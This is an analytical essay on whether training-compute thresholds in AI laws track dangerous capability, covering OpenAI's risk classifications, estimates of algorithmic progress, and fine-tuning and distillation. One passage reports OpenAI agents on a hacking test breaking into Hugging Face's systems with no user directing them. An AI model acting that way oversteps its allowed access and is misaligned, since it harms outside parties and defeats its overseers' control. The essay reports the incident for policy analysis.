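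The critics' best concrete example comes from biology. Biden's order set a special threshold of 10^23 for biological models. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten. Hooker sees no sign that these models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Galactica-120B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama adapted for proteins could also work with biological sequences, but they probably didn't count as biological models, because such sequences weren't the main part of their training data. A developer could exploit this gap by keeping the biological share below half, so that the much higher general threshold would apply.

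Thresholds could also encourage developers to use less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies already have reasons to save compute, and that a threshold adds another. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer with a fixed set of methods can't cut compute without making its model less capable. They regard better methods as ordinary progress, since companies would pursue them anyway. That weakens the charge that developers are cheating, but a more efficient method makes compute a less reliable guide to danger whether the developer found it to avoid the law or to save money.

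Cohere's complaint that the thresholds cover almost no existing models is out of date. Public estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold. Cohere also worries that attention to hypothetical dangers will distract from bias and misinformation, but that concerns what governments should prioritise, not whether compute is a good sign of the dangers they have chosen to address.

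Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise calls it problematic to assume that the 10^25 threshold separates high-risk models from lower-risk ones. He notes that the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. This growth shows that more models will pass the threshold, but not that any model below it is dangerous. A model below it would be dangerous only if the compute needed for dangerous capability fell below the threshold, which could eventually happen as methods improve.

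### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler write that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers and regulators would then evaluate those models and use the results to decide which safeguards are necessary. A few precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, could apply from the start, as long as the developer may drop any that prove unnecessary.

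They justify this with a trade-off. Compute is cheap to measure and available before training begins, but it is a poor guide to risk. Capability tests are a better guide, but they are expensive and need a model that is at least partly trained. So it makes sense to attach light duties to compute and heavier duties to the test results. Other regulators work the same way. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform that size may be harmless.

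This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models, because a company can show in the second stage that its model lacks the capability. It is much weaker for dangerous models that the threshold misses, since they never reach the second stage. A rule that relied on compute alone would have no remedy for this. The AI Act has a partial one, because the Commission can move a model below 10^25 into the upper level, but someone has to notice the model first.

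A model below the threshold can be "probably not dangerous" simply because dangerous models are rare. Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 5 are dangerous and 20 are above the threshold. If 4 of the dangerous models are among those 20, the threshold works well as a filter, and only 1 of the 980 models below it is dangerous. If a regulator instead picked 20 models at random, an average of 4.9 dangerous models would remain among the other 980, but 99.5% of those 980 would still be harmless. So the low probability of danger below the threshold is not evidence that the threshold is in the right place, or that any particular model below it would need much more training to become dangerous.

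A more modest defense avoids this problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers will therefore probably appear first among the largest training runs. This defense depends on compute ranking models roughly by capability, not on anything in particular happening at 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers can test its prediction against later models.

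### Where developers have declared dangerous capabilities

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

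| Date | Model | OpenAI's classification | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model | High in biology and chemistry | Same treatment as ChatGPT agent |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High in biology; below High in cybersecurity | Evaluation of its cyber capability |
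| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Benchmarks and tests by experts |

The first of these declarations was precautionary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could provide meaningful help to novices, but had decided to apply the safeguards anyway. Fortune (2025) was less cautious and reported that the classification meant the agent could provide such help. ChatGPT agent also gives a model from the same family as the earlier o3 a web browser, a terminal for running code and access to outside data. Some of what a user gains therefore comes from the tools, which fits Hooker's point about systems.

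The cyber declarations followed a clearer progression. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be very capable but below High, and expected later models to reach High soon. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI used similar language about Astra and the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

By September OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while producing far less text, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.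 In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The version tested had fewer restrictions than the public one, so it was the appropriate version for judging capability.

### The compute behind the declarations

OpenAI gave no figure for Astra's training compute in either of its September announcements, and there appears to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how many operations it took to train Astra, the model with the clearest declaration of a dangerous capability so far.

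Compute estimates exist for some earlier models, but they don't help much. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. OpenAI first classed a product as High in biology with ChatGPT agent, so GPT-4 had passed the European threshold without that classification. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4, but it comes from another company, so OpenAI's levels don't apply to it.

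GPT-5 is a more informative case, even without an exact figure for its training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used in AI training, says GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5 outperforms its previous models on benchmarks, and it treated the reasoning version as High in biology. GPT-4.5 had no such classification because it came out before ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High in that area. The model that probably used less training compute therefore appears to have been both more capable and closer to a dangerous capability.

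That is a counterexample to Transformer's claim about the leading models, but an uncertain one. Epoch judges only that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's classifications in 2025 were precautionary, so the change in classification between the two models may partly reflect a more cautious company. The case is also compatible with Heim and Koessler's argument, because scaling laws compare models trained in the same way, and GPT-5's reasoning version depended more on post-training than GPT-4.5 did. In 2024, they warned that compute would become a worse proxy if pre-training became less important.

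If a compute threshold is used as a filter and both models are above it, both get a closer look, and their order doesn't matter. If the threshold fell between them, only GPT-4.5 would get a closer look, even though the other model is more capable. This kind of error is especially likely with a high threshold, close to the largest training runs of its time, because small differences in compute then determine which models are covered.

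### Declared levels and actual harm

The classifications are also only judgments about what a model could do. In biology, researchers can check them with a randomised wet-lab trial, in which they randomly assign people to do laboratory work with or without help from AI. One trial using models from mid-2025 found no significant improvement in the results of participants who had AI help. OpenAI first declared a High level in biology in the same period.

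The trial is a good reason not to treat the date of a declaration as the date when the danger became real. Anyone who used GPT-5 to estimate the compute required for biological danger would be relying on a capability that nobody had demonstrated in practice. But the trial doesn't prove OpenAI wrong. The company had said that it lacked definitive evidence, and a result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with a small benefit, or with a larger one for people with different skills. The trial also provides little evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

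In cybersecurity, the opposite error is possible. A level can clearly mark one kind of danger and still be too high to mark where serious harm begins. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that the incident didn't involve Astra, the first model it classified as Critical. So models without that classification had already compromised an outside company, with no malicious user directing them.

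### What this implies about required compute

If a model has a dangerous capability, the minimum compute needed for that capability at the time was no more than the compute used to train the model. If a model lacks the capability, more compute isn't necessarily needed, because its developer may have used the compute poorly. The invented Model B, for example, was trained with the full required amount, but on unsuitable text, and couldn't carry out the attack.

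GPT-4 therefore shows only that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one particular way and didn't declare that the model could give dangerous help with biology. A different training run might have produced that capability with the same compute or less, even with the methods of the time. A regulator can reasonably take some comfort if many developers fail at the same scale, since they are unlikely to have all made the same mistakes. But those failures are evidence of what developers usually achieve with that much compute, not of the minimum compute the capability requires.

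If GPT-5 could give a novice dangerous help, then building that capability in August 2025 required no more compute than GPT-5's total, which was probably less than GPT-4.5's. A full count would also include any larger models OpenAI used to write some of GPT-5's training material, because a developer starting from nothing would have to train those models too or find equally good material elsewhere. Astra sets an upper limit for autonomous cyberattacks, and the evidence of that capability is much better, but there is no public figure for the limit.

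The declarations give one fairly direct reason to doubt that a single compute threshold can mark danger in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology but judged it below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't calibrate its levels so that High means equal danger in each field, and it made the biological classification as a precaution. But if both judgments were right, a threshold set just below the training compute needed for one of these capabilities would have been too high or too low for the other.

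The time between dates in the table doesn't measure the difference in compute between models. About 14 months separate the first High classification in biology from the Critical one in cybersecurity, and in that time developers improved their methods as well as training with more compute. Even if OpenAI published compute figures for every model in the table, readers couldn't tell from them how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods.

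To find the least compute that can produce a dangerous capability, researchers would have to train a series of models with the best available methods, using less compute each time, and test each one for the capability. They would also need to know that no better method exists, which no experiment can establish. No developer appears to have published even such a series of tests at the scale of the legal thresholds.

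## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute required

Even if a developer published such a series of tests, the results would soon be out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, using better architectures, better training settings, and cleaner or better chosen data. This is usually called algorithmic progress.

If methods become g times as efficient every year, then after t years:

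required compute after t years = required compute today ÷ g^t

If the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), a capability that requires 9 × 10^26 FLOP today would require 3 × 10^26 in a year and 10^26 in two.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2026, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2024. The model's effective compute is 10^27 FLOP by 2024 standards, because a developer in 2024 would have needed that much to match it. On this view, a capability corresponds to a fixed amount of effective compute, which takes fewer operations to reach as methods improve. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure, because a developer can count operations but has to estimate g.

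Algorithmic progress also lowers the remaining effort for existing models, even if the models themselves don't change. For example, if a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and a capability requires 10^27 FLOP from scratch, the further compute needed is between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, by the limits given earlier. If methods become six times as efficient over the next year, the requirement from scratch falls to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the further compute needed falls to between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

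### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance, find the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date, and see how fast that amount falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

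They warn that 44x may strongly understate the progress, because this kind of measurement can only start once some model has reached the chosen level, so it misses all the earlier work that made the capability possible. The same capability might have taken vastly more compute with much older methods, so efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. A rate measured on familiar skills could therefore be too low for a dangerous capability that no model has yet.

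The alternative is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss on standard collections of text, and started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had found:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

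N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage with each year of publication, so a billion parameters have a higher effective value in a 2020 model than in a 2015 one. The percentages that best fit the data measure algorithmic progress.

Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and data every 12 months, compute would become twice as effective every 8 months. The compute needed for a given loss did in fact halve roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

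Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who co-wrote that study, says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that its formula makes a clearly false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit counts some of the benefit of those methods as an effect of compute, and g comes out too low. The estimate is too high if the best methods belong to developers with little compute. Ho also reports an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

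Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, and assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. Estimating k required families of models that shared methods but differed in compute. Enough data existed for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

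The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, and they give an overall range of 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

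### Estimates from models that catch up

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which applies the simple method to language models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required falls 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusts more gives 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

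Two Alibaba models illustrate the speed of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40x a year.

But the individual lines range from 2x to almost 30,000x a year, and some pass through only two or three models. With so few models, the timing of releases can produce an absurd result. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year.

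One commenter suspected that Scher's results came mainly from two models with unusually high training compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x, so they weren't the main cause. The commenter withdrew that claim and agreed that 3x is too low for this kind of progress, but still considered the method unreliable. After also considering other research, Scher estimates 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

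### Why the estimates differ so much

Rates of 3x and 60x can both be right because they measure different things. Scher measures how quickly other developers can match performance that a model has already reached. The studies by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and Ho, Denain and colleagues try to measure something closer to how much further a developer could get with the same compute.

Matching an existing capability is easier than developing it first, because the later developer knows it is possible, may have read about the methods, and can often use the earlier model as a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the compute. That is nominally a gain of about 33 times, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also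 doesn't help a leading developer surpass the best existing model in the same way, because there is no better model to learn from.

Catch-up rates overstate how fast required compute falls, because required compute includes the compute used to train any teacher model. They are better suited to a developer who already has access to a capable model and wants to copy it using less compute.

The estimates also cover different parts of training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pre-training. Scher's scores reflect post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave it out. He thinks this makes little difference, since post-training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models he studied. A larger problem is that reasoning models perform better partly because they do more computation for each answer. The smaller Qwen model took less compute to train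 than its predecessor but more to run, because it wrote much longer answers.

Test scores may also exaggerate progress. Developers often build newer models with particular benchmarks in mind, and some test questions and answers end up in the training data. The higher scores make the compute required for a real-world ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, seem to fall faster than it does.

Some other estimates are closer to the low end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, and Anson Ho estimates from this and similar models that efficiency improved by 2x to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, notes that Epoch AI's figure of about 3x is close to a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to a 3x estimate based on the falling price of using AI models. The price-based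 estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models' designs aren't very different. He thinks better data is part of the explanation. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. He also thinks some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

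Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to reconstruct, from individual improvements, the 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by the estimate of roughly 3x a year. They took a small version of a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reversed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older architecture called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so measuring improvements one by one and combining the results overstates the total. Even with published estimates for changes they couldn't test, the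 gain stayed below 100x.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained both architectures at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute required by 352x. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of following Kaplan and colleagues, gave another 3.7x at that scale. All other improvements contributed 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x over the period, or 2.1x a year.

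According to Anson Ho, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The study also left out better training data and post-training. Still, it shows that at least one major improvement saves more compute as models get larger. The formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used assumes the same saving at every scale. They acknowledge that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to test this in detail.

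If savings do grow with scale, the measured value of g depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing new but trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary dense transformer, the new models would remain twice as efficient, so efficiency would not seem to improve at all. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers could mistake the growing advantage of one old invention for a steady flow of new ones.

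The decay formula starts with the compute required using today's methods, so g must also measure improvement over today's methods. A rate measured against 2012 methods could be 2x or 3x a year even if the compute required for a future dangerous capability weren't falling at all.

There could also be a minimum amount of training compute that better methods can't reduce. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller. In arbitrary units, a capability of 1,000,000 then requires a T of 10,000 when A is 100, and a T of 1,000 when A is 1,000. Raising A to 10,000 saves nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the better methods. But the paper also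 suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. In that case, they might find different kinds of savings if compute stopped growing.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* avoids much of this problem by holding the data and model size fixed, and finds that efficiency improves by only about 1.6x a year.

### When required compute would reach a threshold

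Suppose a capability requires 10^27 FLOP today, and a law applies above 10^26 FLOP. The required compute must fall tenfold to reach the threshold. If it falls by a factor of g each year, that takes log(10) ÷ log(g) years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Years until 10^27 falls to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, reconstructed from separate improvements | 2.1x | 3.1 |
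| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6x (range 1x to 50x) | 1.3 |
| Anson Ho | Best guess for all training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 0.8 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 0.6 |

After that date, a developer with the best methods could produce the capability without crossing the threshold. The compute required would take twice as long to fall to the European threshold of 10^25 in each case.

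The last two rows apply only if a model with the capability already exists. Until then, there is no model to catch up with or to train others on, so one of the slower rates is a better guide. The date also depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows for any dangerous capability. If the capability actually required 10^28 FLOP today, the date would be 2.1 years later at 3x a year, but only about seven months later at 60x.

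All these dates assume that g stays constant, which the historical data can't confirm or rule out. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scaling could change over time, and some predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that leading models began improving faster in April 2024, when the yearly rise on their capability scale went from 0.35 to 0.69. If training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the *Rosetta Stone* formula implies that g was about 2 before the change and about 15 after it. The tenfold fall in required compute would take 3.3 years at the earlier rate but 10 months at the later one. A regulator who set a threshold in early 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have overestimated the time until that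 fall by more than two years.

This calculation is rough because it uses the uncertain value of k from the Llama models. The method for finding changes of pace also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations where progress hadn't sped up. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

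These models are another reason to doubt that g is constant. Anson Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-time efficiency gain of about 10x on some benchmarks. In the example above, a gain of that size would cut required compute from 10^27 to 10^26 almost at once. Gundlach and colleagues also think that progress comes in occasional large steps separated by long periods of small improvements. They add that progress could slow if energy, chip supply or regulation stops training runs from growing. The dates in the table are therefore best read as averages, and required compute could fall to these levels much earlier or later.

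### What efficiency does for leaders and latecomers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better methods. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. The developer with the most compute tends to reach a new capability first, and others follow as the cost falls.

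With invented numbers, suppose that a dangerous capability requires 2 × 10^27 FLOP today, that methods become ten times as efficient each year, and that three developers have fixed amounts of compute:

| Developer | Compute for one training run | Can reach the capability after |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 year |
| Second developer | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 years |
| Third developer | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 years |

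The leader's model is above both the American and the European threshold. The second developer's is above only the European one, and the third's is below both. By the time the second developer reaches the capability, the leader can train a model that would take 2 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and that model may have new dangerous capabilities.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models with the same capability. In the example, the authorities would have a year after the leader's model appeared to learn what it could do before anyone could match it using less compute than the American threshold. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous training would have to come down as required compute falls, and that lowering it would stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics chip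 could train a dangerous model.

The example gives every developer the same yearly gain. If savings grow with scale, small developers benefit less from new methods than the example suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over about a decade, methods may have become only about 20 times more efficient for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands of times at 2023 scale. Distillation, however, helps small developers by letting them benefit from a large developer's training run. How quickly latecomers follow may therefore depend on whether they can access the leader's model.

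### Whether limits on compute would slow the progress

Researchers need compute to develop better methods, so limiting compute might also slow the progress that lowers the compute required. To investigate this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the number of operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps.

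About half of the innovations would have been possible even under very strict compute caps, whether Barnett capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 or capped hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, typically because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only a short test on many chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls on AI chips would slow it much in rival countries. The laws described earlier would slow it even less, since they attach duties to large training runs and don't cap compute.

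The study probably underestimates how much compute went into these innovations. Published papers rarely include failed experiments, and other researchers often do the compute-intensive work of checking that a method still helps in large models. The study also leaves out post-training and anything that companies developed in secret. But researchers working under a cap would have used compute more sparingly, so the innovations may have been possible with less than was used.

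Half of the innovations also don't necessarily account for half of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed far more than any other change they studied. The transformer was also one of the innovations on Barnett's list that took less compute to develop. The original experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which together were slower than one H100, so a cap of eight H100s wouldn't have prevented its invention. But if the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a cap on training runs would have kept developers from getting most of the benefit, and might have kept them from learning how valuable it was.

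Developing new methods also takes more compute each year. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

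## How far an existing model is from danger

Better methods lower the compute required to train a dangerous model from scratch, but a developer that already has a capable model doesn't need to start over. The model may lack only a narrow skill, such as keeping to a plan through a long task. Erben and colleagues describe pre-training as a foundation on which the right post-training can build new capabilities, sometimes with little extra compute. The further compute needed (F) can then be a tiny fraction of the compute already spent (S).

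Fine-tuning can give a model a dangerous capability while barely changing its total compute, the quantity to which the threshold applies. If a developer takes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 1% to fine-tune it, the total rises to 5.05 × 10^25, whether the model has improved slightly or learned to break into a computer network.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in performance without the improvement. For example, if a fine-tuned model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores as well on a test as a plain model trained with 10^26, the gain is 10.

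Heim and Koessler cite this study and a related one for gains equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites the same study for the claim that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Those figures describe models from 2023, but Anson Ho lists a more recent estimate for early reasoning models of about 10x on some benchmarks, which is within the 5-to-20 range.

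Each figure applies to a particular model and test. Training that is worth a factor of 20 on mathematics problems may not help at all in chemistry. A gain on a benchmark also doesn't show how much closer a model is to a dangerous capability.

Even so, gains of this size change how much compute a regulator would think a capability requires. Suppose a plain pre-trained model would need 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain capability. Suppose also that fine-tuning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but takes only 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A developer could then reach the capability with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A regulator who had tested only plain models would overestimate the compute required by a factor of about ten, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators to base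 thresholds on what finished products such as ChatGPT can do.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of selected examples. It took less than 10% of the original training compute for the three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos examine.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve narrow skills. According to Erben and colleagues, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard school mathematics test. After fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic examples, a model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. Small models still seem unable to reason flexibly across subjects, and studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Even so, fine-tuning could make a large model dangerous if the model already has most of what an attack requires and lacks only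 one narrow skill.

The AI Act counts fine-tuning before deployment, and California's SB 53 counts a developer's own fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos were writing about Biden's order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer might therefore have stayed below 10^26 by presenting part of a large training run as fine-tuning. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26.

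They recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or across several, because there is too much fine-tuning to track all of it. Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama when they wrote. They derive the 15% from the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, a 2% fall in loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the compute. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

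The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same improvement would take 50% more compute. The calculation also treats all of the loss as reducible, although it uses data from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose scaling law includes a constant that no amount of compute removes. More importantly, the 15% rule could identify pre-training that was labelled as something else, but it would not cover a 1% run that taught a model the one skill it lacked.

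### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason through problems step by step.

Reinforcement learning can take far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Post-training took an estimated 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, or about 25% as much as pre-training. Erben and colleagues think reasoning improved disproportionately for that amount of compute, but caution that one model may not be representative. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, so it seems better suited to hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails, than to laboratory biology.

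Training compute is easy to undercount because much of it goes into producing the attempts a model learns from. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move, but only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

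The imbalance is usually smaller for language models. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a model generates four tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes 8 FLOP per parameter and training takes 6, so a count that omitted generation would miss more than half the total. The AI Act's broad wording appears to include both. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also explicitly count reinforcement learning.

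### Distillation

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a more capable "teacher", also lets a developer reuse the work behind an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT. In another experiment, the best students matched ordinary models while using 60% less compute.

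The savings are smaller for a developer who wants to surpass the teacher. In a related reinforcement learning technique, in which a new system learns from an older one, researchers cut training by a factor of 10 to 15 when matching the older system but only 2 to 5 when surpassing it.

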